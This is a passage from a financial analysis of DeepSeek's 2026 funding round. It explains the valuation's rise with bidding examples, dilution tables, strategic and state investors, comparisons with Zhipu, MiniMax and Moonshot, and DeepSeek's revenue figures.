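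There are several possible explanations. The Information's figure was "at least" $300 million, so DeepSeek may have wanted more and named a small sum in case investors were not interested. DeepSeek's initial minimum of 5 billion yuan per investor is some evidence for this. At April's exchange rate, that was about $730 million, more than twice the whole sum in the first report. However, Liu Jing does not say when DeepSeek set this minimum, and it may have done so only after the sale had grown.

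Liang may instead have started the sale to set a price for the staff options, then enlarged it in late April or early May, as he came to understand what competing with Mythos would cost and saw that investors would pay for it. This fits the dates best. If so, The Information's sources were right about why the round became so large but wrong, or at least oversimplified, about why it began. They were speaking in late June, when they already knew that the round had raised $7.4 billion, and competition with a new rival explains a sum that large better than a plan to reassure staff does.

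### What Liang told investors

Liang has not explained the fundraising publicly, but he spoke to his investors for about four hours in an online meeting in May. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to 20 May. A Chinese transcript hosted by the financial site Gelonghui began to circulate in July, with a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

Bloomberg could not verify the transcript either. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that Liang suspended the second round partly out of frustration at the online reports of his comments to investors. This is weak evidence that the transcript is genuine, because a forgery might have annoyed him just as much. Liu Jing's article is better evidence, because it appeared on 18 June, about a month before the transcript spread, and contained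 several of the same remarks. A forger could have copied those and invented the rest, but it would have taken a lot of work to invent four hours of technical discussion, including a dropped connection and Liang asking an investor to repeat questions. The transcript is probably genuine in substance, but its wording is less reliable because it contains many errors typical of speech-recognition software.

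According to the transcript, Liang told investors that keeping his team together was DeepSeek's greatest core interest and perhaps its only one. As long as nobody left, he said, DeepSeek was certain to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever people can), and money was not a problem. He called losing staff the company's biggest risk, and said the current funding round had greatly reduced it because staff now held options worth a lot of money. If the most important and longest-serving people stayed, he expected the others to stay too, even with fewer options.

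This strongly supports the Financial Times' April account, and it comes from the person who made the decision. By 20 May, though, DeepSeek had chosen most of its investors, and the Financial Times had already reported a valuation of about $45 billion. Liang was also asking these investors not to poach his staff, so he had a reason to stress how much the staff mattered.

He wanted to spend all the new money on computing power. DeepSeek already had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of it delivered in the previous month or two. He said a newly bought machine would earn back its cost in about ten months, while money in the bank earned about 2 per cent. He would have liked to spend everything within half a year but did not think he could, because too few chips were for sale at reasonable prices. He said the purchasing department would have done extremely well if it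 managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026.

A shortage of cash did not hold DeepSeek back that spring. By his own estimate, three-fifths of a 50-billion-yuan round would probably still be unspent at the end of the year. The recent deliveries also show that DeepSeek was adding computing power before the round closed in June and, since large orders take time to fill, perhaps before Anthropic announced Mythos.

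The round looks small next to DeepSeek's longer-term computing needs. Liang said that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to process each piece of text, while the largest Chinese ones used tens of billions. He estimated that to train a model of the American size, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting chips for research, and that it could not afford them even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. Huawei had allotted it about 16,000. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* highlights Liang's remark that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant chips".

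Liang could say both that money was no problem and that a lack of resources was the main gap between China and the United States, because in 2026 DeepSeek could not buy chips fast enough to use up its money. If more chips came on the market in later years, it would need far more money than it had. A large reserve would let it buy whatever became available.

The transcript may also mention Mythos. An investor asks how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between continual learning, an unsolved problem, and coding agents that could reach the level of "Office" and then of "MIS". These are probably mishearings of Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models, particularly as another investor asks soon afterwards about matching "O4.7". The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, an English translation of selected questions and answers, explains "MIS"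 as DeepSeek's own training software, Miles, but the investor uses the term for a level of ability in coding agents.

If so, Liang answered that reaching Opus was fairly certain but that Mythos was only a goal. Elsewhere he conceded that DeepSeek was still well behind a rival's large unreleased model, probably Mythos. To get closer, DeepSeek would need a model that used perhaps 150 billion parameters at a time, and it could start training one at the end of the year at the earliest. Liang was clearly thinking about the American lead in May, and it gave him a use for more computing power, but he did not tell investors that Mythos was why he had come to them.

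### How the price and the size of the round fed each other

Liang could not have raised billions of dollars at April's valuation without giving up a large share of DeepSeek. If the company raised $7.4 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, the buyers would own about 43 per cent of it (7.4 ÷ 17.4). At $45 billion, they would own about 14 per cent (7.4 ÷ 52.4).

| Pre-money valuation | Stake sold for $300 million | Stake sold for $7.4 billion | Liang's 89.5 per cent after the $7.4 billion sale |
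|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.9 per cent | 42.5 per cent | 51.4 per cent |
| $20 billion | 1.5 per cent | 27.0 per cent | 65.3 per cent |
| $45 billion | 0.7 per cent | 14.1 per cent | 76.9 per cent |

The last column assumes that Liang bought none of the new shares, though he planned to buy more than anyone else. The larger sale would have brought him close to losing his majority at a $10 billion valuation, but at $45 billion he could raise the same sum and keep more than three-quarters of the company.

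A potential investor described this effect to the Financial Times in May, saying that Liang might use the higher valuation to raise more money for computing capacity. Two days later The Information reported the target of up to 50 billion yuan. If Liang had needed billions all along, he would have had to ask for them in April, at whatever price he could get.

The higher price made a large round affordable but did not oblige DeepSeek to hold one. Selling 14.1 per cent of the company at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion would have raised about $1.6 billion, more than five times the sum in the first report. Liang apparently did not want to sell that much in April, so he must also have become more willing to part with shares. The cost of computing and seeing Mythos are both plausible reasons.

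The terms investors accepted may have helped. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, nearly all of them put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights and with a five-year ban on selling. A founder who sells shares on these terms gives up some future profits but very little control. If Liang had been sure in April that investors would agree to this, dilution would have worried him less, even at $10 billion, but he probably could not have been sure until he saw how many wanted to buy.

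A larger round can also raise the valuation, partly because the post-money figure includes the new cash. Investors may also pay more per share if they think a laboratory with plenty of chips has a better chance of building a leading model. But offering more shares normally lowers the price, because the seller has to find buyers who are less keen or have less money. DeepSeek ran into this problem because few Chinese funds that invest for profit could put even 3 billion yuan into a single deal, according to Liu Jing, and several asked whether they could split their investment among more than one of their funds. DeepSeek cut the minimum investment from 5 billion yuan to 1.5 billion.

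## How competing investors pushed the price up

In April DeepSeek was offering no more than 3 per cent of its equity, according to Particle News' *Tencent, Alibaba Said to Eye DeepSeek Stake*, but many investors wanted it. The Information's source said their interest had doubled the target valuation to $20 billion.

### How a small sale finds its price

Suppose that DeepSeek offers three lots of 1 per cent each, and that six investors want one lot apiece. They disagree about what the company is worth. The highest valuations they would accept are $60 billion, $50 billion, $40 billion, $25 billion, $15 billion and $12 billion. (The numbers are invented, and the valuations are post-money, so a lot costs 1 per cent of the valuation.)

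| Valuation asked | Cost of one lot | Investors still willing | Lots for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | 6 | 3 |
| $20 billion | $200 million | 4 | 3 |
| $30 billion | $300 million | 3 | 3 |
| $45 billion | $450 million | 2 | 3 |

At a valuation of $10 billion, DeepSeek has enough lots for only half of the investors, so it can raise the price and still sell all three lots. Once the valuation passes $25 billion, only three investors remain. Above $40 billion, DeepSeek can no longer sell every lot. The price therefore settles between $25 billion and $40 billion.

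Bargaining determines where in that range the price settles. A founder who needs money to pay next month's salaries will probably take $25 billion. Liang had no urgent need for cash and was considering other ways to value the staff's options, so he could hold out for closer to $40 billion. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* similarly argues that investors accepted his conditions because he was not raising money to survive. His threat to walk away was also believable because he had turned investors down for several years, but it could not make anyone pay more than they thought the shares were worth to them.

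If two more investors join, with limits of $55 billion and $45 billion, the price rises to between $45 billion and $50 billion, although nobody has changed their mind about DeepSeek. A larger sale lowers the price, and to sell five lots to the original six investors, DeepSeek would have to accept a valuation of $15 billion or less.

Disagreement among investors also raises the price of a small stake. The six limits average about $34 billion, but a single lot would sell at a valuation of between $50 billion and $60 billion, because only the two investors with the highest limits affect the price. In April, there was some debate about how to value DeepSeek because it preferred open-source technology to making money, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Seeks $20 Billion Valuation as Tech Giants Weigh Investment* (2026), which summarises The Information's report.

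The highest bidder has often overestimated what the shares are worth by the most, a problem economists call the winner's curse, and experienced investors bid less to allow for it. Hearing that Tencent and Alibaba want the same shares can weaken that caution, because it suggests that other well-informed investors also value the company highly. Investors in a funding round usually pay the same price per share, so new investors raise the price only if the seller decides to ask everyone for more. The Next Web instead says that each new institution raised the valuation the next one had to meet.

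DeepSeek seems to have done that between 17 and 22 April. If it started with a cautious price and then found too many willing buyers, the target could have doubled in five days without any news about the company's technology. Only one anonymous person gave this explanation, though, and a seller would want other bidders to hear it. The talks with Tencent and Alibaba were better sourced, so at least some of the interest was real.

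### Why the price kept rising as the sale grew

The example fits May less well. By 8 May DeepSeek was hoping to sell perhaps 14 per cent of itself instead of 3 per cent, which should have lowered the price, yet the reported valuation had more than doubled since late April. Demand must have grown a lot, either because more investors had joined or because investors had come to think DeepSeek was worth more.

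Liang's own purchase made the larger sale easier. In the final deal, outside investors were to supply only about 30 billion of the 50 billion yuan and Liang the rest, according to Bloomberg's *China's DeepSeek close to sealing US$7 bil funding in historic AI deal*. At a post-money valuation of 350 billion yuan, DeepSeek therefore had to find outside buyers for about 8.6 per cent of the company.

A high price helped Liang more as an owner than it hurt him as a buyer, because he held 89.5 per cent of the existing shares and was buying only two-fifths of the new ones. If he put in 20 billion yuan and outsiders 30 billion at a pre-money valuation of 300 billion, he would end up with 82.4 per cent of the company. At 68 billion yuan, roughly the original $10 billion, the same investments would leave him with 68.5 per cent. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* (Jiang and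 Chen, 2026) also presents his decision to lead the round as a way to keep steering the company.

Liang's investment is weak evidence that the price was fair, because his money went into a company that he would still mostly own. The outsiders' 30 billion yuan is much better evidence, because an outsider who overpays loses the difference to the other shareholders.

The second round shows that strong demand does not have to raise the price. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* reported that in the autumn DeepSeek doubled the amount it was raising to 100 billion yuan, while the pre-money valuation stayed at about 500 billion yuan. DeepSeek met the extra demand by selling more shares. In April it had wanted to sell almost none, so demand had more effect on the price.

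### What Tencent and Alibaba stood to gain

A venture fund makes money only if it can sell its shares for more than it paid. A strategic investor (a company in a related business) may also gain customers or technology, or keep them from a competitor, so it can afford to pay more for the shares.

Tencent and Alibaba compete in AI and in cloud computing, which means renting out computing power. DeepSeek needed large amounts of computing power, and The Mainstream's *Tencent and Alibaba explore investment in DeepSeek amid rising AI competition* notes that both companies could supply it. Suppose a venture fund and a cloud company both value DeepSeek at $20 billion, so a 1 per cent stake is worth $200 million. If the cloud company expects the stake to bring it contracts with $100 million of profit, it can pay up to $300 million, which implies a valuation of $30 billion. If it would also lose $50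 million of existing profit if its competitor got the stake instead, it can pay up to $350 million, which implies a valuation of $35 billion.

Neither company in this example thinks DeepSeek is worth more than $20 billion. The implied valuation is so much higher because the stake is small. If the stake were 10 per cent of the company, the same $150 million would add only $1.5 billion to the valuation.

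It is unclear how large such benefits were in practice. Tencent did not need shares to use DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Tencent was already testing one in the Chinese version of its messaging app WeChat, which has more than a billion monthly users. If the transcript of the May investor meeting is genuine, Liang thought a machine he bought would pay for itself in about ten months, which suggests he was not eager to rent from Tencent. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) argues that closer ties could help Tencent keep up with its domestic rivals. That is plausible, but a much vaguer benefit than a contract.

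Tencent proposed buying up to 20 per cent of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was reluctant to give up so much control, according to the source in Al-Eqtisadiah's version of the Bloomberg report. That stake was nearly seven times the 3 per cent that DeepSeek reportedly meant to sell. Even at a valuation of $20 billion, it would have cost $4 billion, about three-quarters of the $5.2 billion that the same article says Tencent planned to invest in AI in 2026. A company considering spending that much was unlikely to drop out because 3 per cent cost $600 million instead of $300 million.

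But Tencent presumably also wanted influence. A 20 per cent shareholder can usually expect a board seat, while a holder of 2 or 3 per cent often gets none. Refusing the larger stake kept DeepSeek's shares scarce but made each one less useful to Tencent. Tencent eventually invested 10 billion yuan, according to Bloomberg, for less than 3 per cent of the company at a valuation of 350 billion yuan, so it was apparently willing to pay the higher price without the influence.

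Alibaba took part in the early talks but did not invest. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site relaying another outlet, cites a source close to DeepSeek who said the two companies could not agree on terms. DeepSeek wanted as few restrictive conditions as possible and had other investors to turn to. This account is third-hand and comes from the seller's side, but it fits a company with too many bidders, which can get better terms as well as a better price.

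Alibaba's departure weakens the idea that its rivalry with Tencent drove the whole rise. When the Financial Times reported the $45 billion valuation on 6 May, it named Tencent as still in the talks and did not mention Alibaba. If Alibaba had already left, the rivalry explains the doubling in April better than the rise in May. But Tencent may not have known that Alibaba had left, and so might still have been willing to pay more to keep it out.

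Anhui Korrun's July filing is another reason not to overemphasise strategic motives. A fund in which the luggage maker's subsidiary had invested paid 2.90 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 per cent stake in DeepSeek. That implies a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (Baptista, 2026). The fund accepted roughly the same valuation as Tencent, even though the luggage maker has no computing power to rent to DeepSeek.

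Strategic investors still mattered because they bought so much. Tencent and CATL, a battery manufacturer, put in about 15 billion yuan between them, half of the outside money. Without them DeepSeek would have had to find other buyers for those shares, probably at a lower price. CATL also had a business interest in the deal. The Information reported on 22 May that CATL planned to invest while stepping up its efforts to sell power equipment to AI data centres. By then the reported valuation had already been at $50 billion for two weeks.

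### Liang's stake rises to 34 per cent, or 84, or 89.5

On 27 April, during these talks, DeepSeek raised its registered capital (the sum that owners formally commit to pay in) from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liang supplied the entire increase. His direct stake rose from 1 to 34 per cent, while that of a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en fell from 99 to 66 per cent, Liu Xiaojie reported the next day in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*.

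Registered capital has little to do with market value. Liang's 5 million yuan (about $730,000) bought a third of the enlarged company. At the $20 billion valuation then under discussion, a third was worth nearly $7 billion. The transaction rearranged ownership among existing owners and doesn't indicate what an outsider would pay.

Liu Xiaojie put Liang's total ownership after the increase at 84.3 per cent, a figure several later accounts repeat, while the Financial Times gave 89.5 per cent. The lower figure is probably out of date. Dataconomy's *Why DeepSeek's CEO is turning down millions in funding* (2025) reported that he already owned 84 per cent in March 2025, and buying a third of the company's shares would almost certainly have raised his total.

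The two totals fit together if 84.3 per cent was his share of the old capital:

Before: 8.43 million ÷ 10 million yuan = 84.3 per cent

After: (8.43 million + 5 million) ÷ 15 million yuan = 89.5 per cent

Both figures measure Liang's economic stake in DeepSeek, which may be smaller than the share of votes he controls. CIW says he controls the Ningbo partnership. If so, he can probably vote its entire 66 per cent stake, including the part other people own economically.

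DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* interprets the increase as protection against new investors. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles, so anyone with more than a third of the votes can block them. But if DeepSeek sold even a 3 per cent stake in new shares, Liang's direct stake would fall from 34 per cent to 33.0 per cent, just too little for a veto, unless he bought some of those shares himself. He also hardly needed a personal veto while he controlled the partnership. The direct stake looks more like insurance in case the partnership's ownership changed later.

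Bidders could see that they would have little say in how DeepSeek was run, which should have put off anyone paying for influence. The next valuation the press reported, nine days later, was more than twice the previous $20 billion, so any deterrent effect was small compared with the forces pushing the price up.

### Which state fund was bidding

The Financial Times had named the Big Fund as the prospective lead investor, while Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) named the national AI fund. The Big Fund is the national AI fund's main backer, so people could easily have used one fund's name for the other.

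The national AI fund was a more natural buyer than the Big Fund because it exists to invest in artificial intelligence. The Big Fund had raised $47 billion in 2024 to invest in semiconductor equipment and materials, and according to the Financial Times it had not publicly backed any other Chinese developer of large language models. The national AI fund was also the one that took part in June. It had at some point planned to lead the round, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources in an article that Mint reprinted as *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The Financial Times was therefore probably right that the state wanted to lead, and right about where much of the money came from, but Reuters' source identified the buyer more accurately.

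### Whether state money moved the price

The Next Web credits part of the rise to a "strategic premium" from the Big Fund's involvement. It argues that state investors can bring government customers and regulatory protection, and that their interest marks a company as important to the country. This could reduce two large risks for private investors: that regulators would turn against DeepSeek, and that it would never find paying customers.

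A state fund may also pay more because it can accept a lower return. If everyone expected DeepSeek to be worth $100 billion in five years, a venture fund that wanted to triple its money by then could invest at a valuation of no more than about $33 billion, ignoring dilution. A state fund content with 5 per cent a year could invest at about $78 billion. One of the Financial Times' sources made a similar point in April.

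State backing also has drawbacks. The Next Web mentions content controls and expectations that DeepSeek would favour domestic customers, and Liang had long worried that a link to Beijing would put foreigners off his models. But such backing is now fairly common. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 a year before 2018, according to PitchBook data reported in Fortune. Having a state fund as an investor no longer makes a company unusual, although an offer from one to lead a round of this size still might.

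Foreign investors could have had little effect on this price, although The Next Web also says that they raise their estimates when a state fund shows interest. The United States had barred its own investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and DeepSeek preferred to take only yuan. Any premium had to come from Chinese bidders, who depended less on a newspaper report to learn that Beijing cared about DeepSeek.

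The timing is hard to interpret because Bloomberg's $40 billion may have been DeepSeek's valuation or MiniMax's. The figure appeared 13 days before anyone reported that the state fund might lead the round. If it was DeepSeek's, the fund could have added at most $10 billion. If it was MiniMax's, most of the rise came in the same two weeks that the fund emerged as a possible leader. The fund must also have been talking to DeepSeek for some time before four people told the Financial Times about it. The dates therefore do not rule out an effect on the May price, but they make the fund an unlikely cause of April's doubling.

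Later events are stronger evidence against the theory that the prospect of a state lead was holding the price up. The national AI fund invested about $150 million, which the Journal's sources called a significant reduction from its initial plans. That was about 1 billion yuan of a total of some 51 billion, or 2 per cent. If the theory were right, the price should have fallen when the fund invested so little. Instead, the valuation in the Korrun filing was slightly higher in yuan than the $50 billion reported in May.

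The fund's participation may matter more than the amount it invested. People familiar with the deal described its participation to Bloomberg as a major endorsement from Beijing, and an investment of one billion yuan can signal that endorsement nearly as well as ten billion. Other investors may also have settled on a price while they still expected the state to lead, and then seen no reason to renegotiate. Nobody has reported when or why the fund reduced its planned investment. It may even have done so because other bidders had made the shares too expensive.

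State interest probably made some private investors more comfortable with a valuation of $45 billion or $50 billion in May, but they are much less likely to have needed that reassurance. Outside investors other than the fund put in roughly 29 billion yuan at about that valuation, for shares they could not sell for years.

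## Rival companies' prices and DeepSeek's own business

Investors could learn little about DeepSeek's value from its accounts, because it had earned almost nothing and Liang disclosed few figures. But they could see what other investors were paying for shares in Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, three Chinese companies that also build large language models.

### Two ways to value by comparison

The usual way to value a company that has no market price is to divide a comparable company's valuation by its revenue, then multiply the first company's revenue by the result, called a multiple. If a rival with revenue of $100 million is worth $3 billion, the multiple is 30, and a company with revenue of $50 million would be valued at $1.5 billion. Caixin (2026) gives two examples from January, when Zhipu and MiniMax had just listed in Hong Kong. Soochow Securities valued Zhipu at about HK$51 billion,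 or 30 times its expected 2026 sales, which implies sales of about HK$1.7 billion. Citic Securities valued MiniMax at about HK$53 billion, using OpenAI and Anthropic as comparisons. By 17 April, MiniMax's stock market value was five times Citic's figure.

The method hardly works for a company with almost no revenue. An analyst can instead forecast profits several years ahead, as JPMorgan did for Zhipu, whose shares trade under the name Knowledge Atlas. In a report of 26 April, summarised in Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek 'Shocks' Knowledge Atlas and MINIMAX-W, but JPMorgan Argues* (2026), JPMorgan expected Zhipu to make an adjusted profit of 20.36 billion yuan in 2030 and assumed that investors would pay 30 times that. It then discounted the result by 15 per cent a year, since money expected later is worth less now.

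Value in 2030: 30 × 20.36 billion = 611 billion yuan

Value at the end of 2026: 611 billion ÷ 1.15⁴ = 349 billion yuan, or about $51 billion

JPMorgan's own target of HK$950 a share comes to about $54 billion, so its calculation must have differed slightly.

The same calculation in reverse shows that DeepSeek would need a profit of about $0.6 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $10 billion, and about $2.9 billion to justify $50 billion. JPMorgan forecast 2030 profits of about $3.0 billion for Zhipu and $2.3 billion for MiniMax. An investor could therefore justify $50 billion by expecting DeepSeek to do about as well as Zhipu. DeepSeek's 2026 accounts could not have shown whether that expectation was right.

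### What the three rivals were worth

Zhipu was worth about $7.1 billion on its first day of trading, 8 January, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). PYMNTS, summarising The Information, says that Zhipu and MiniMax both went public at less than $10 billion. For MiniMax, that figure must be based on its offer price, because Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Inc. (HKG:0100)* (2026) puts its value at HK$106.69 billion, or $13.6 billion, at the close of its first trading day, 9 January.

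Most of Zhipu's increase came before DeepSeek's talks became news. On 1 April its shares rose 32 per cent to HK$915 after it reported that its revenue had more than doubled, according to *Zhipu’s Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* (Liu Jia, 2026). At that price, its 446 million shares were worth about $52 billion.

Moonshot was still private, so its valuation changed only when it raised money. Fortune (2026) reported that a January round valued it at $10 billion. In April the Financial Times reported that Moonshot's last round had valued it at $18 billion, whereas The Information reported that Moonshot was seeking that valuation in a new round. By mid-May it had closed a round at roughly $20 billion, up from $4.3 billion six months earlier, according to *How to Value DeepSeek* in the newsletter genaiassembling.

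| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax | DeepSeek, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | $52 billion | – | – |
| 17 April | – | $34 billion | at least $10 billion |
| 23 April | $58 billion | $34 billion | more than $20 billion |
| 24 April | about $53 billion | about $31 billion | – |
| 27 April | about $51 billion | about $28 billion | – |
| 28 April | $46 billion | – | – |
| 6 May | $52 billion | – | about $45 billion; up to $50 billion |

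The values for 23 April and Zhipu's value for 6 May come from the Financial Times. Those for 24 and 27 April were calculated by applying the reported daily falls to the 23 April figures. The rest are based on share prices or market values in Hong Kong dollars, converted at 7.82 to the US dollar. These include Stock Analysis' figure for MiniMax on 17 April and the 28 April figure from its *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026).

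DeepSeek's first reported valuation of $10 billion was about a sixth of Zhipu's, less than a third of MiniMax's and a little over half of Moonshot's. It matched the valuation investors had given Moonshot in January. At $20 billion, DeepSeek was slightly above Moonshot, and at $45 billion it was between the two listed companies, MiniMax and Zhipu. Every valuation in the reported range can therefore be defended by comparing DeepSeek with one rival or another.

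Private investors would normally want to pay less than the price of a listed rival, because they cannot easily sell their shares. If, for illustration, an investor wanted a 30 per cent discount and invested at a $50 billion valuation, they would have to think DeepSeek worth about $71 billion as a listed company, well above Zhipu's value on any date in the table.

### Rivals' shares fell as DeepSeek's price rose

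DeepSeek's valuation did not move in step with its rivals', which suggests that their prices were not driving it from day to day. Between the Financial Times' two reports, DeepSeek's valuation rose by 125 per cent from $20 billion, while Zhipu's fell by 10 per cent. Moonshot's rose by only about 10 per cent.

The listed companies' market values also fell for a time. Zhipu's market value on 28 April was a fifth lower than the figure the Financial Times had reported five days earlier. Investors negotiating with DeepSeek that week could have used the fall to ask for a lower price.

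Rivals' prices could still have caused part of the rise, with a delay. DeepSeek's shares had never traded, so a gap between its value and its rivals' could last until somebody negotiated a price. Zhipu had already reached $52 billion when DeepSeek was reportedly seeking a $10 billion valuation, and the first serious bidders may have noticed how cheap that was. This would explain why there was room for a large increase in April, but not why investors went from comparing DeepSeek with Moonshot to treating it as Zhipu's equal in less than two weeks.

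Zhipu's share price and DeepSeek's valuation diverged again from the middle of May. Zhipu's shares rose 36.9 per cent on 13 May, helped by reports that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of more than $900 billion, according to GMT Eight's *Hong Kong AI Stocks Surge on Anthropic Fundraising and Benchmark Results* (2026). They touched HK$1,993 on 29 May, according to Lee's *From scarcity to execution*, about double their price on 6 May. DeepSeek's valuation barely changed between early May and the signing of the deal in June. The buyers may already have settled on a price, but an owner who based it on Zhipu's share price would have been tempted to ask for more.

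Zhipu's market value was also based on trading in a small part of the company. Stock Analysis' *HKG:2513 Statistics* counts 106 million of its 446 million shares, or 24 per cent, as available to the public, but the actual number may have been much smaller. JPMorgan expected restrictions on selling to end for 5.8 per cent of the shares in July and for another 90.3 per cent in January 2027. If both are percentages of all the shares, only about 4 per cent could be traded in April. Most mainland investors also could not buy the stock until the trading link between Hong Kong and the mainland included it, which JPMorgan expected in June. The scarcity of shares therefore accounted for part of Zhipu's $58 billion value, as it did for DeepSeek's valuation when the company meant to sell 3 per cent of itself.

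### What DeepSeek earned and lost

DeepSeek's revenue in 2025 was about $7 million, according to the research firm Sacra. The Information later reported, citing two people who knew the company's financial data, that revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times the total for 2025, which agrees with Sacra's figure. DeepSeek lost 935 million yuan in 2025 and about 715 million yuan in those seven months, according to the summary in The Standard.

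Adding the loss to the revenue gives costs of about 1.19 billion yuan for the seven months, ignoring tax and other income. That is about $300 million a year, which is consistent with the low end of the $300 million to $500 million range that a person close to DeepSeek had given Tech Buzz China.

Annualized revenue figures, which scale recent revenue up to a full year, make the company look much larger. For a growing company, they exceed what it has earned. Three people told The Information in July that DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million, mostly from selling access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use them. In September Liang told investors that it had reached $1 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal's report in Mint. He was raising money at the time, and no published accounts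 confirm the figure.

The July figure is equivalent to about $37.5 million a month, more than half of everything DeepSeek had earned since January, so revenue must have grown very quickly towards the end of the period. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue was $12 million at the end of 2025, or $1 million a month. If revenue had grown at a constant monthly rate from then until July, it would have reached about $8 million in April and totalled about $90 million over the seven months. The actual total was lower, so April's revenue was probably lower too. DeepSeek's annualized revenue during the talks was therefore probably below $100 million, although investors may not have known even that.

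### Price against revenue

In the table below, the ratio is the valuation divided by the revenue.

| Company | Valuation | Revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $10 billion | $7 million (2025) | 1,400 |
| DeepSeek | $20 billion | $7 million (2025) | 2,900 |
| DeepSeek | $50 billion | $7 million (2025) | 7,100 |
| DeepSeek | $50 billion | $121 million (January–July 2026, scaled to a year) | 410 |
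| DeepSeek | $50 billion | $400–500 million (annualized, July) | 100–125 |
| DeepSeek | $50 billion | $1 billion (annualized, September) | 50 |
| Zhipu | $58 billion | $104.8 million (2025) | 550 |
| Zhipu | $58 billion | $284 million (first half of 2026, doubled) | 200 |
| MiniMax | $34 billion | $79 million (2025) | 430 |
| MiniMax | $34 billion | $233 million (first half of 2026, doubled) | 150 |
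| OpenAI | $500 billion | $22.8 billion (first quarter of 2026, times four) | 22 |
| Anthropic | $380 billion | $30 billion (annualized, early 2026) | 13 |

Relative to revenue in 2025, the only full year anyone could have checked in April, DeepSeek was already more expensive than its listed rivals at a valuation of $10 billion. At $50 billion, its ratio of valuation to revenue was about 13 times Zhipu's.

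With hindsight, the first-half figures allow a fairer comparison. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* gives Zhipu's revenue as $141.95 million, and TechNode's figures for MiniMax's two businesses add up to $116.5 million. These imply ratios of valuation to revenue of 150 to 200, which would have valued DeepSeek, with its $121 million in revenue, at between $18 billion and $25 billion. The $20 billion reported in late April was therefore about what DeepSeek's 2026 revenue would justify by its rivals' standard, and $50 billion was at least twice that.

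Faster growth can justify a higher ratio. DeepSeek's average monthly revenue in January to July was about 17 times its 2025 average, while Zhipu's first-half revenue was nearly five times that of a year earlier. But DeepSeek's growth started from a tiny base, and much of it came after the $50 billion valuation was reported. By September revenue had partly caught up, and the ratio was 74 at the valuation of about $74 billion that the Journal reported for the second round.

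OpenAI and Anthropic were far cheaper relative to revenue. The table values OpenAI at the price at which its employees reportedly sold shares in 2025. OpenAI later raised $122 billion, presumably at a higher valuation, but even at twice the valuation in the table, its ratio of valuation to revenue would be only 44. At Anthropic's ratio, DeepSeek would have needed nearly $4 billion of revenue to be worth $50 billion, although Semafor contrasts that valuation with the astronomical ones of its American rivals. Investors in all the Chinese companies were paying for growth that had mostly not happened yet.

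### A company without a business model

There were other reasons to doubt the valuation besides the high ratio. One of the Financial Times' April sources suggested that the natural buyers of DeepSeek's shares were state funds that did not need a profit. If so, the price they paid would be weak evidence of future profits. DeepSeek also gave its models away, so other companies could sell access to them without paying it anything. An analyst cited by Semafor argued that it was pointless for DeepSeek to try to match its American rivals' computing budgets, because it was raising money only in China and had limited access to American hardware. If that is right, investors should not have expected DeepSeek to grow as those rivals had.

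The reply is that DeepSeek had little revenue because Liang had not tried to earn any. In March 2025 the company published an estimate of the revenue it would earn if it charged full price for all use of its V3 and R1 models. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* gives that revenue as $562,027 a day, against $87,072 for renting chips. This is just over $200 million in revenue a year, about 29 times what DeepSeek earned in 2025. DeepSeek said its real revenue was substantially lower, partly because its app and website were free. The estimate is an upper limit, because many people who use a free chatbot would stop if they had to pay.

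DeepSeek's price rise in August 2026 is better evidence. The company raised the API prices of its latest flagship models by 2.3 to 4.5 times, according to Global Times' *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China’s AI commercialization?*. Annualized revenue then rose from less than $500 million to $1 billion, which The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes partly to the higher prices. An analyst quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, thought growing demand mattered most. But prices rose by more than revenue did, so they could account for the whole increase without any growth in use. Either way, DeepSeek could roughly double its revenue by charging more, and most customers seem to have stayed.

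Investors could not have known this in May, but they had some reason to expect a change, because The Information reported in a headline on 8 May that DeepSeek was planning "revenue efforts". A buyer who thought Liang would start charging properly had little reason to care about sales of $7 million.

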